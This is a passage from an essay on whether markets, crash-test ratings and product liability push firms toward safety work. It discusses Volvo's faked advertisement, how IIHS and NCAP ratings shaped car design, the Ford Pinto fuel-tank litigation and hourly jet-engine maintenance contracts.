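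Volvo withdrew the advertisements, paid Texas $316,250 in investigation costs, and apologised in 19 Texas newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. A vice president said the company had learned only about a week earlier that its advertising agency and the production company had modified the cars. He described the commercial as a dramatisation of a real event in Vermont in 1988. Mattox replied that labelling it a dramatisation would not have made it legal in Texas.

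The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law on deceptive advertising, acted the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo, Agency Fined $150,000 Each for TV Ad* (1991) reports that Volvo and its advertising agency each agreed to pay $150,000 without admitting guilt. It was the first time the FTC had made an advertising agency pay as well as the advertiser. Clarence Ditlow, who ran a consumer group for car safety, told the newspaper that Volvo "got caught" only because its mistake was so flagrant.

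Volvo's engineers were by then completing the side-impact system based on years of crash data, but the advertisement used none of that work. It showed a spectacle that was easy to understand but involved a danger that hardly any driver faces. Owners could not have discovered the deception by driving their cars, and exposing it took a tip and an official with legal powers. Volvo's two payments came to $466,250, a small sum for a car maker, so the embarrassment probably mattered more. In September 1991 the company returned to network television with a new agency and a commercial showing a crash test. The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return* describes the "extraordinary precautions" Volvo took to keep the test honest.

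### Whom the research protected

Volvo's research protected mainly the people inside Volvos. The database records their injuries, and the resulting features hold them in place or cushion them. Volvo also let other carmakers use its seat belt patent for free, which helped protect people in other cars. Pedestrians gained much less, though independent crash ratings later gave carmakers a separate reason to consider them.

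Volvo's stated goal also focuses on people inside the car. On its current safety page, *Safety is in our DNA*, Volvo Cars says it aims for nobody to be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo, and concedes that it has "yet to achieve" this. Since 2020 it has limited the top speed of its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph), which also helps people outside the car but which some buyers might see as a drawback.

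In 2025 Volvo introduced what it calls a multi-adaptive safety belt, now available in its electric EX60. Jakobsson and Broberg found that injury risk in recent models is highest in crashes with more than one impact. These crashes vary so much that standard tests, which simulate a single collision, represent them poorly.

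## Crash-test ratings and what they leave out

Volvo's engineers could learn from their crash files how to protect people in Volvos, but shoppers could not use those files to compare a Volvo with a Ford. Other car makers also crash-tested their own cars, but in Europe before 1997 they followed no common method and did not publish the results, according to CarSession, a motoring website. Crash-test ratings, which are published scores from a standard test, let buyers compare cars.

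### Three programmes and who pays for them

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, started the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978 with public money. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, NHTSA wanted market forces to push car makers beyond the legal minimum. It crashed cars 5 mph faster than the mandatory standard required, to reveal differences between them.

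Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and it began rating cars in 1995. Insurers have contributed $600 million to IIHS and its sister data institute, according to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026). Insurers pay for many of the injuries that crashes cause, so they have a financial reason to want safer cars.

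Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, with backing from the British, Swedish and Dutch governments and the international motoring federation (FIA).

Car makers' efforts to score well in crash tests are marketable safety research, because the companies expect buyers to reward a high score. But much of the testing that makes this research marketable depends on governments and insurers.

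### From a crash to a rating

The original IIHS side-impact test, as Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, describe it, works as follows:

1. Engineers drive a 1,500 kg barrier, shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup, into the side of a stationary car at 50 km/h (31 mph).
2. They take 16 measurements. One is how close the pillar between the front and rear doors ended up to the centre line of the driver's seat. Others come from sensors in the dummies and indicate the risk of injury to the head, neck, torso, and pelvis or thigh.
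3. Fixed thresholds convert each measurement into a mark of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Each body region receives the worst mark among its measurements.
4. IIHS adds up demerits for the car's structure and the four body regions to reach an overall mark on the same scale.
5. IIHS publishes the mark. Cars that do well enough across all its tests also receive a "Top Safety Pick" award, and IIHS changes the criteria for the award in most years.

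NHTSA uses crash-dummy readings to estimate the chance of a serious injury, then converts that estimate into one to five stars. Since 2006, car makers have had to print the stars on the window sticker of every new car, according to AAA's *Safety Ratings*. The first Euro NCAP ratings gave cars up to four stars for protecting the people inside, based on a frontal and a side crash. Laboratory tests of the bonnet and bumper produced a separate pedestrian rating, according to The AA, a British motoring organisation.

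Each of these scores simplifies a lot of data. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the door pillar ends up almost in the same place in two cars, at 12.4 cm and 12.5 cm, but only one car gets the top mark because the threshold falls between them. They estimated that a continuous score would cut deaths by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the US, by leading more buyers to choose safer cars. The estimate assumes that prices and car designs stay the same; if prices adjust, the reduction falls to 5.2%. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also pointed out that testers crash only one car of each model, so nobody knows how much the score would vary if they repeated the test.

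### Effects on sales

IIHS introduced a new frontal test in 2012, and Volvo's S60 was one of the cars that did well. IIHS then surveyed Volvo dealers. According to *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, dealers who supplied figures sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18% more Volvos overall.

The next year, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after IIHS had tested small SUVs. Sales of the Subaru Forester, which won an award, rose by 14%, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which earned the lowest mark, fell by only 2%, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. IIHS's president concluded that "safety sells", whereas American car makers had drawn the opposite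 lesson from Ford's campaign.

These surveys are weak evidence. They rely on figures that some dealers volunteered, the Volvo comparison covers only two weeks, and IIHS had an interest in showing that its ratings matter.

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used new-car sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to estimate how an IIHS safety award affects demand. IIHS keeps changing the criteria for its award, so a car with the same test marks can win in one year and miss out in another. Holding the individual marks constant, they found that an award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which for a typical model means a rise in market share from 0.6% to 0.66%.

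The 11% includes the effect of any advertising that followed the award, so it is a better measure of the award's value to a car maker than of how much buyers care about safety. Using national sales from 2013 to 2017, Liu and colleagues also found that awards increased demand. Buyers seemed to respond to the award and ignore the more detailed ratings. Households with children were no more likely than others to own an award-winning car.

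### Designing for the test

Car makers redesign their cars in response to ratings. When Euro NCAP published its first results, the industry claimed that no car could earn four stars for occupant protection. Volvo's S40 did so five months later, as Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* recounts. The Renault Laguna earned the first five-star score in 2001, and the European Commission reports that manufacturers increasingly treated five stars as the goal for all new models.

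Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence in the IIHS measurements. In 2015, many cars' readings for the door pillar and the dummy's ribs were just inside the threshold for the best mark, as one would expect if engineers aimed for the threshold and had little reason to go further. The improvements also tended to come with new designs. Just after a major redesign, a car had a 14% chance of newly winning an award, compared with 3% for other cars.

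The test IIHS introduced in 2012 shows both the strength and the limits of this response. In the older "moderate overlap" test, 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, and by 2012 nearly every car earned a good mark. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars involved less of the car's front. The new "small overlap" test runs 25% of the car's width into a rigid barrier at 40 mph, imitating a crash in which the front corner hits a tree, pole or another car. The impact often misses the main structural rail, so the passenger compartment has to withstand most of the force.

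According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), only about 10% of the first vehicles tested were rated good, and 40% were rated poor. By 2016, thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those were then rated good.

IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side because every car has a driver. In 2016 its engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good mark on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the marks they would have received:

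| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the passenger door opened. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the structures of these two SUVs differed between left and right. The Forester and CX-5 looked the same on both sides but also performed much worse on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side.

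Some of the gap had innocent causes. The structure around the steering wheel and pedals also braces the driver's side, and the differences in the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be chance. IIHS had also encouraged car makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* reproduces a statement in which Toyota said it had started there so that drivers would not have to wait while it re-engineered both sides.

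IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the other side, so car makers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the contrast suggests the RAV4 was weak on one side because nobody tested it there.

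IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017. That year vehicles averaged 2.3 out of 4 on the passenger's side and 3.4 on the driver's side, a gap buyers previously had no way of knowing about. By 2023 nearly every vehicle tested earned a good mark on both sides, so publishing the passenger-side score seems to have fixed the problem within about six years.

### Deaths in rated cars

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared drivers in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. After adjusting for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight, they found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal cars, though the 5% result could be chance. Crash records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the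 study had to include all frontal crashes. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger.

Earlier research summarised by Schumacher and colleagues found that drivers of cars rated good in the side test had a 70% lower risk of dying in side crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. For the moderate overlap test, drivers of good-rated cars had 74% lower odds of dying in head-on crashes. Across all crashes, the estimated reduction was 34%, with a margin of error that included no effect.

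These comparisons share a weakness with Bohlin's belt study, since careful drivers may choose well-rated cars. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the car from that of the driver. They reasoned that cars with readings just inside and just outside a threshold should protect people almost equally well, so any jump in death rates there must come from differences between drivers. They estimated that drivers of award-winning cars were about 22% less likely to die because of their own habits. After they allowed for this, the crash measurements still predicted deaths, so the tests do reflect real differences in protection.

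In their 2026 paper, Schumacher and colleagues estimated how many lives the whole IIHS programme had saved. Suppose *F* people die in rated cars in a given year, a good mark lowers the death rate by a fraction *E*, and the share of rated cars with a good mark has risen from *G*₀ to *G*. Then:

lives saved = *F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

For example, if 1,000 people died, a good rating cut the risk of death by 20%, and the share of cars with that rating rose from 10% to 90%, the formula estimates that about 195 lives were saved. The estimated total for all the tests and years from 1999 to 2024 is 48,352 lives. At the US government's value for preventing a death, that is worth $538 billion, nearly 900 times what insurers had contributed.

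The estimate of 48,352 lives saved depends heavily on *E*, which the researchers calculated from death rates per registered vehicle. They calculated it separately for people with and without seat belts, but did not adjust for the driver's age or sex or the car's weight. If careful drivers account for part of *E*, the estimate is too high, though the researchers say their values are close to those in earlier studies that did adjust for drivers. All three researchers work for IIHS, and they released the paper before peer review. NHTSA declined to estimate how many lives either rating programme saved after NCAP's first few years, because it had already counted improvements such as airbags that arrived at the same time. Ratings probably saved many lives, but the evidence does not support such a precise figure.

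### Pedestrians and people in lighter cars

The crash-test scores that sold cars measured how well they protected the people inside. In the first Euro NCAP results, no car scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians, which Global NCAP takes as a sign that manufacturers were not designing cars to protect them. By 2005 the programmes in Europe, Japan and Australia tested pedestrian protection, but the US programme did not.

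Harm to pedestrians is an externality, so a separate pedestrian score did little to persuade buyers to pay for a softer bonnet. European law has required pedestrian tests for new types of car since 2005. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of a single overall star rating, so a car maker that wanted five stars had to protect pedestrians as well as occupants.

The US has moved more slowly. In 2024 NHTSA proposed a mandatory standard for protecting pedestrians' heads and decided to add pedestrian protection to NCAP from model year 2026. In 2025 it postponed the NCAP change by a year.

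A heavier car protects its own occupants in a collision but puts people in the other car at greater risk. In 2004, the economist Michelle White described the result as an arms race in which buyers choose heavier cars to protect themselves from other people's heavy cars. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer (2014) estimated that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of a death in the other vehicle by 47%. Duong and Scott put the increase at 31% in more recent Texas crashes.

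American ratings leave out both this danger and the protection that weight gives the buyer. Hitting a fixed barrier imitates a crash with a car of the same weight, so NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal scores only between vehicles within 250 pounds of each other. A small car and a large pickup can both earn five stars, although the people in the small car would be in much more danger if the two collided.

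A score that counted weight would give buyers more accurate information, but it would encourage them to buy heavier cars, which could make the roads more dangerous for everyone. Duong and Scott estimated that buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle on the road, and that the immediate cost in other people's deaths could reach $215 million. Their model implies that award winners avoid more deaths than occurred in the first place, so these amounts deserve little trust, though the direction of the effect is more believable.

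### Why the ratings worked

Every car faced the same test, so a good mark meant the same thing for a Volvo as for a Ford. The testers were also independent of the car makers. Euro NCAP kept publishing when the industry attacked its tests, and IIHS could check the passenger's side of cars it had already praised. Volvo's monster truck advertisement had no independent tester.

The testers also had to keep making the tests harder. GAO warned in 2005 that most cars earned four or five stars from NHTSA, so car makers had little reason to improve and buyers had little to compare. By 2019 the share was 98%, according to FairWarning's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019). IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 because nearly every vehicle passed. By 2025 its moderate overlap test focused on back-seat passengers, as IIHS's *News releases* show. Euro NCAP reorganised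 its ratings in 2026 to cover the period from ordinary driving to rescue after a crash.

Finally, crashes are common enough that researchers can check whether the scores predict deaths, though this takes a very large number of cars. In the data from Liu and colleagues, about 10 drivers per million vehicles died each quarter in cars without an award, and about 8 in cars with one. Over a year, that would be roughly 40 deaths per million cars without the award and 32 per million with it, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Over ten years, a million cars of each kind would have about 398 and 315 deaths, a gap about three times as large as chance would typically produce. If deaths were a thousand times rarer, researchers would need to follow a billion cars of each kind for ten years to be equally sure.

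## The Ford Pinto and product liability

About fifteen years after its safety campaign, Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. Buyers did not yet have crash-test ratings, and fires after rear-end collisions were too rare for owners to learn of the risk from experience. But people injured in the fires could sue, so the Pinto is a fair test of whether product liability makes firms do safety work that buyers do not ask for.

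### How the fuel tank failed

Ford started designing the Pinto in 1968 at the urging of Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, who wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The most detailed account of the design is the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a lawsuit over a Pinto fire. The court had to read the evidence as favorably as possible to the people who had won at trial, so its account leans against Ford.

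The judges found that Ford rushed the project and let styling settle much of the engineering. European and Japanese makers usually put the tank of a small car above the rear axle, because a short car has little room to crumple. Ford put the Pinto's tank behind the axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space. In a hard rear impact:

1. The other car crushed the back of the Pinto and drove the tank forward.
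2. The tank hit the differential housing, the casing around the gears on the rear axle. An exposed flange and a row of bolt heads on the housing could puncture it.
3. The seams between the rear wheel wells and the floor came apart, and fuel could spray through the gaps into the passenger compartment.

Ford knew from its own crash tests that Pintos leaked fuel at 21 mph. It ran the tests partly to see whether the car would meet a proposed federal rule, which would have required 1972 cars to survive a 20 mph crash into a fixed barrier without significant leakage, and cars built from 1973 to survive one at 30 mph. Ford also tested possible fixes. Cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank held their fuel at 21 mph, and cars with the tank above the axle passed at 31 mph.

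The remedies were cheap, according to the evidence that the court accepted:

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing beams along and across the rear | $4.20 |
| Rear axle with a smooth housing | $2.10 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| All four | $15.30 |

With all four changes, the tank should have survived a hit from a large Ford sedan at 34 to 38 mph.

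Gary Schwartz, a law professor, challenged parts of this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on how people assign blame in such cases, describes his findings at length. An expert witness against Ford in a later trial conceded that the Pinto's bumper was about as bad as those of three competing small cars. Witnesses in *Grimshaw* disagreed about whether a bladder was practical. Schwartz also cited documents suggesting that Ford first planned to put the tank over the axle but changed its mind because of difficulties with the hatchback version. These points make Ford's choices look more ordinary, but Ford still sold a car that had leaked in its own tests.

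### The crash and the verdict

In May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A faulty carburettor float flooded the engine, and the car stalled in the middle lane. The driver of a Ford Galaxie braked to between 28 and 37 mph but could not avoid hitting it. The Pinto caught fire on impact. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived severe burns over his whole body and faced ten more years of surgery.

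After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw $2,516,000 in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which courts impose to punish a wrongdoer and deter others. Gray's family received $559,680. The trial judge thought the punitive award excessive and ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million instead. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in 1981, nine years after the crash.

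The appeal judges believed that $3.5 million would still deter Ford. They pointed out that the federal penalty for breaking car safety standards was at most $800,000 for a related series of offences. But $3.5 million was only about 0.05% of Ford's net worth of $7.7 billion and 0.36% of its 1976 profit. (The judges' own percentages are about ten times smaller, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

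A better comparison is with the cost of fixing the car. Ford later recalled about 1.4 million Pintos and similar cars. At $15.30 per car, the four changes would have cost about $21 million. Ford had to pay a total of about $6.6 million in this case. For a company that looked only at its own costs, avoiding one such loss would not have justified the changes, but avoiding four would have. The jury's original award was about six times the cost of the changes.

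California law also made Gray's death much less expensive for Ford than Grimshaw's injuries, because a family suing for wrongful death could not claim punitive damages. The representative of Gray's estate could have claimed them in a separate action but never brought one.

### The memo about burn deaths

Many people know the Pinto through a Ford memo that put a price on burn deaths. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), an investigative article by Mark Dowie, made the case notorious, and the magazine published the memo's figures alongside it. They compare the benefits and costs of preventing fuel leaks:

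| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | **$49.5 million** |
| Changes to cars | 11 million × $11 | $121.0 million |
| Changes to light trucks | 1.5 million × $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Total cost** | | **$137.5 million** |

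Ford's calculation concerns the static rollover test, a federal test for fuel leaks when a vehicle is turned over, according to the heading that Mother Jones (1977) printed above the figures. It does not concern rear impacts. This contradicts the usual retelling, in which Ford worked out that it would be cheaper to let Pinto owners burn and pay their families than to spend $11 a car. Ford wrote the memo for the regulator, and the 12.5 million vehicles it counts are roughly a year's sales for the whole American industry, about nine times the number of cars in the Pinto recall. The $200,000 was a value for a life lost, to weigh against the cost of a rule, and was not a forecast of what Ford would pay in court.

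The memo can still be criticized because its conclusion depended on a low value for a life. If its estimate of 180 deaths was right, the rule would have been worth its cost at any value above about $690,000 per death. At the compensation paid in *Grimshaw*, 180 deaths and 180 injuries would have cost about $554 million, four times the cost of the changes, so court awards could have reversed the conclusion. That figure probably overstates what manufacturers would have paid, since Grimshaw's injuries were extreme and many victims never sue or win.

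The judges in *Grimshaw* relied on other documents, including a report on how much Ford would save by delaying fuel-system changes until a federal standard required them. The report, discussed at a product meeting in April 1971, is much closer to the popular story than the memo is, and it covers Ford's own cars. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top managers knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money. Ford had dismissed Copp, so he may have held a grudge, but his successor confirmed that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

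The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) questioned whether anyone made a single decision to sell a dangerous car. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, they used original documents and interviews to argue that the Pinto was a routine product of separate departments, each doing its own job. The evidence in *Grimshaw* partly fits this, because engineers signed off to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs. Two engineers told Copp that they were worried but that management would not change the design if it cost money. A company can reach a bad result this way without anyone comparing the whole risk with the whole cost, but the court still held Ford responsible.

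### How dangerous the Pinto was

Schwartz compared the Pinto's record with those of other cars, using federal crash data and Ford's own analyses. The rates below are per million cars on the road per year:

| Measure | Pinto | Comparable cars |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in all crashes, 1975 | 299 | 327 |
| Deaths in all crashes, 1976 | 322 | 338 |
| Fatal accidents with fire | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Deaths in rear-impact crashes with fire, 1975–1980 | 2.74 | 2.24 |

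The Pinto was somewhat safer overall than the average subcompact and about average for fatal fires, but it was worse in rear-collision fires, for which it became famous. A passage by the writer Malcolm Gladwell, reposted on Slashdot, uses Schwartz's work to compare the Pinto with all cars. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos accounted for 1.9% of cars and 1.9% of fatal fires, but 4.1% of deaths in rear-collision fires. This gap is wider than the one among subcompacts because the comparison includes large cars, which have more room to crumple.

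These numbers are small enough to need caution. At 2.74 deaths per million cars, the 1.4 million recalled vehicles would have had about four such deaths a year, so one or two more or fewer would change the rate a lot. The 1975–1980 figures also include later Pintos with a better fuel system, which makes the original design look safer than it was. The comparison group includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine in the back and its fuel tank in the front. The federal records cover people who died in crashes with a fire but don't show whether the fire or the impact killed them.

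Some of the Pinto's rivals had similar weaknesses. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran a full-size Plymouth into a parked Chevrolet Vega at about 40 mph and a Datsun into a parked Pinto at about 38 mph. Both parked cars leaked fuel. In the Pinto, the differential housing tore the tank. But the Vega had passed rear-impact fuel tests that the Pinto failed.

Rear-impact fires accounted for less than 1% of deaths in Pintos. Even a perfectly informed buyer choosing among small cars could reasonably have bought one, so market pressure to fix the tank would have been weak. Gladwell estimated, as reported in Fortune (2015), that too few traffic police in Oregon caused more deaths in an average year than the Pinto fires and two later car-defect scandals did in total. His estimate is a reason to hire more police, but it does not excuse Ford for leaving out a $15 repair that it could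 have made whatever Oregon did.

### The recall, the federal standard and the Indiana trial

Lawsuits helped bring the problem to the regulator's attention. In the mid-1970s the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate the Pinto, using information from lawyers who were preparing cases against Ford. The centre passed the same material to Dowie, and Copp told Schwartz that he had been a major source too. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 1977. The *Grimshaw* jury reached its verdict early in 1978, and in June Ford agreed to a recall, just before the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a critical report. Ford fitted a longer filler pipe, a new seal on the fuel cap and a plastic shield between the tank and the bolts.

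These events came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, the press and the regulator used evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers had gathered. This weakens Polinsky and Shavell's argument that liability adds little for popular products because reporters and regulators already watch them.

By then new cars also had to pass a federal test, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 301, which limits how much fuel may leak after a crash. The standard at first covered only frontal crashes, and added rear impacts at 30 mph from the 1977 model year. NHTSA had proposed a similar rear-impact requirement for cars built from 1973. Because of the delay, the early Pinto broke no federal standard for rear impacts, but NHTSA still treated it as defective and a jury still punished Ford.

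The standard has an uncertain record. In 1983 the government estimated that it prevented about 400 deaths and 6,500 crash fires a year, for $8.50 a car. *Polishing up the Pinto* puts the reduction in the death rate at 27%, from a small base. By 1990, with more data, government researchers found fewer fires in passenger cars but no effect on deaths. They also found that fires in fatal crashes had become more common, mainly because cars on the road were older. The Center for Auto Safety's *Who Pays the Bill?* called the standard a failure, citing nearly 1,800 deaths in crashes with fire in 1988, about 500 more than in 1975. That rise does not prove the standard was ineffective, because more of the cars on the road in 1988 were old. By contrast, the abstract of *A Perspective on Automobile Crash Fires*, a 1985 engineering paper, claimed that no reliable data justified further rules.

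In 2000 NHTSA announced that it would raise the test speed to 50 mph. According to the evidence in *Grimshaw*, a fuel tank above the axle would have survived a crash at that speed.

After a fatal Pinto crash in Indiana, a grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, the first such charge against a car maker over a faulty design. The case depended on a narrow question about how Ford had handled the recall, though the company's lawyers also defended the design. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that the state should never have brought the case. A conviction would have carried a fine of at most $30,000, so the main punishment would have been damage to Ford's reputation.

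### Whether lawsuits changed the engineering

Ford had reason to fear punitive damages before it designed the Pinto, but it still approved the fuel tank. The California Court of Appeal held that, after a 1967 drug case, any manufacturer should have known it could face punitive damages for knowingly selling a dangerous product.

The federal rule seems to have had more influence on the engineers. Ford tested the Pinto against the proposed standard, and its reports from 1970 and 1971 discuss the standard's requirements and what Ford could save by waiting for it. Ford added reinforcing beams to the Pinto in 1973 and made the rest of the changes for the 1977 models, when the rear-impact rule took effect. This is consistent with Ford treating the law as its target, and with the accident studies discussed earlier, in which the growth of liability was hard to connect with fewer accidents.

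Liability can also harm safety engineering by making firms reluctant to study safety trade-offs. The judges in *Grimshaw* condemned Ford for weighing lives against profits. Yet two weeks before the case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court had encouraged manufacturers to weigh the risks of a design against its benefits. Schwartz thought many firms avoided such analysis because juries found it unconscionable. Firms still faced this risk in 1999, when a jury awarded $4.9 billion against GM over a fuel tank, a sum the courts later cut to around $1 billion. Lawyers for burn victims say GM had calculated that payouts would cost $2.40 a car and a repair $8.40.

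If that account is accurate, GM deserved to lose. But a company's lawyers could draw the wrong lesson and discourage engineers from writing such estimates down. Shielding cost-benefit work from juries would remove some of the fear of recording it, but it would also have hidden the April 1971 report. Discouraging these estimates is a serious problem for rare disasters, because a firm can find those risks only by analysing them in advance.

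### Where liability works

Courts are well suited to cases like *Grimshaw*. There was a wreck to inspect, a survivor, and a known manufacturer that could afford to pay damages. An expert could trace the burns to a punctured fuel tank and the puncture to a bolt or flange. Because such fires recurred, later victims could use evidence that the first plaintiffs had paid to uncover, and Ford could expect to pay damages more than once.

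Claims can also reveal a defect before anyone has proved it in court. In 2001 NHTSA moved to recall Firestone tyres of a kind fitted to most new Ford Explorers, even though the tyres had met the agency's standards. Its case drew on the rate of customer claims against Firestone. That rate is an imperfect measure, because many drivers whose tyre fails buy another without making a claim. Firestone at first intended to fight, then concluded that public hearings would hurt its reputation more than a recall.

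Even in these favorable conditions, liability worked slowly. People were still driving unrepaired Pintos six years after Gray died. When a defect kills about four people a year, a firm can correct it after the first lawsuits and prevent later deaths, though not the first ones. If the first failure kills thousands, a correction made after the lawsuits comes too late for all of them.

Courts also need to trace an injury to its cause. The government's researchers could not separate deaths by fire from deaths by impact across thousands of crashes, but a jury could do so for one Pinto from the condition of the car and its occupants. When a product instead adds a few cases to a common disease, the harm can be found only in statistics, not in any individual case.

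## Jet engine reliability and the airlines that paid for it

Pinto owners had almost no way to learn that the fuel tank was dangerous before it burst, but airlines know far more about the engines they buy. They run the same type of engine for thousands of hours a year, log every fault, and lose money whenever an engine stops. If informed buyers can make firms pay for safety work in any industry, they should be able to do so in this one.

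### What a failure costs an airline

When an engine malfunctions in flight, the crew may shut it down and land at the nearest suitable airport. The airline then has to look after the passengers, find another aircraft and repair the engine. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates as high as hundreds of thousands of dollars a day when an unplanned engine removal grounds a fully loaded wide-body aircraft. Unplanned repairs in the paper's own data took several weeks on average. It also notes that customers often pay far more to maintain such products than to buy them, so a cheap engine that keeps breaking down can cost more overall.

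Airlines judge engines by a few standard measures:

- The in-flight shutdown rate is the number of engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine flight hours. A twin-engine aircraft on an eight-hour flight adds 16 engine hours.
- Dispatch reliability is the share of scheduled departures that leave without a cancellation or a long delay (usually more than 15 minutes) for technical reasons.
- Time on wing is how long an engine stays on the aircraft before it has to go to a workshop.

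A large airline can learn quickly from engine shutdown rates. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule, gives the example of 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day. That fleet accumulates 730,000 engine hours a year. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, or one per 50,000, it would have about 15 shutdowns a year, enough for the airline to notice if a rival engine did much better. A fleet of ten would have one or two, so a difference between two engines could easily be luck.

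Passengers don't see how reliable an engine is, but they do notice a late departure. The US government has published airlines' punctuality figures since 1987, so airlines can advertise a good record. An airline that buys a reliable engine to protect its timetable also gets fewer failures in the air. Much of the work on engine reliability therefore counts as marketable safety research, even though airlines were largely paying for punctuality.

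### Engines by the hour

In 1962 Bristol Siddeley, a British engine maker that later became part of Rolls-Royce, began replacing engines and accessories for a fixed price per flying hour under a scheme called Power-by-the-Hour. Its first customers flew the HS125, a small business jet with Viper engines. Rolls-Royce (2012) says the scheme aligned the interests of maker and operator because operators paid only for engines that performed well. By 2012 Rolls-Royce was selling similar contracts to business-jet owners as CorporateCare and to airlines as TotalCare. AINonline's *Rolls-Royce Boosts CorporateCare Network And Services* (2012) reports that CorporateCare had just begun to cover regular borescope inspections, in which a mechanic looks inside the engine with a thin camera.

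Under the older arrangement, the airline pays for parts and labour each time an engine needs work. Parts have high profit margins, so the maker can earn more from an engine that fails more often. Under an hourly contract, the maker pays for repairs and earns nothing while the aircraft is on the ground.

Guajardo and colleagues give several reasons why the contract might not make engines more reliable. It works like insurance, so the airline has less reason to treat its engines gently, and the airlines that work their engines hardest have the most to gain from signing up. The maker could also keep aircraft flying by stocking more spare parts instead of improving the engines. And its reputation and aviation law might already force it to make engines as reliable as it can.

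The study used Rolls-Royce's records from July 2002 to July 2007 to test the effect. About 40% of the engines under each type of contract had needed an unplanned removal. The main analysis measured flying hours per unplanned removal for these 305 engines, which belonged to 48 customers. The average was 6,575 hours under hourly contracts and 6,016 under the older kind. An ordinary regression adjusting for factors such as the engine's age and the size of the owner's fleet reduced the gap to 30 hours, which was not statistically significant.

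The researchers then modelled which customers choose hourly contracts. Customers with large fleets tended to choose them, and the results suggested that these customers' engines would have failed more often anyway. After this correction, hourly contracts added 2,525 hours between unplanned removals, and the researchers estimated the overall improvement at 25–40%. More planned maintenance explains part of the gain, and the researchers think better work at each workshop visit may explain the rest.

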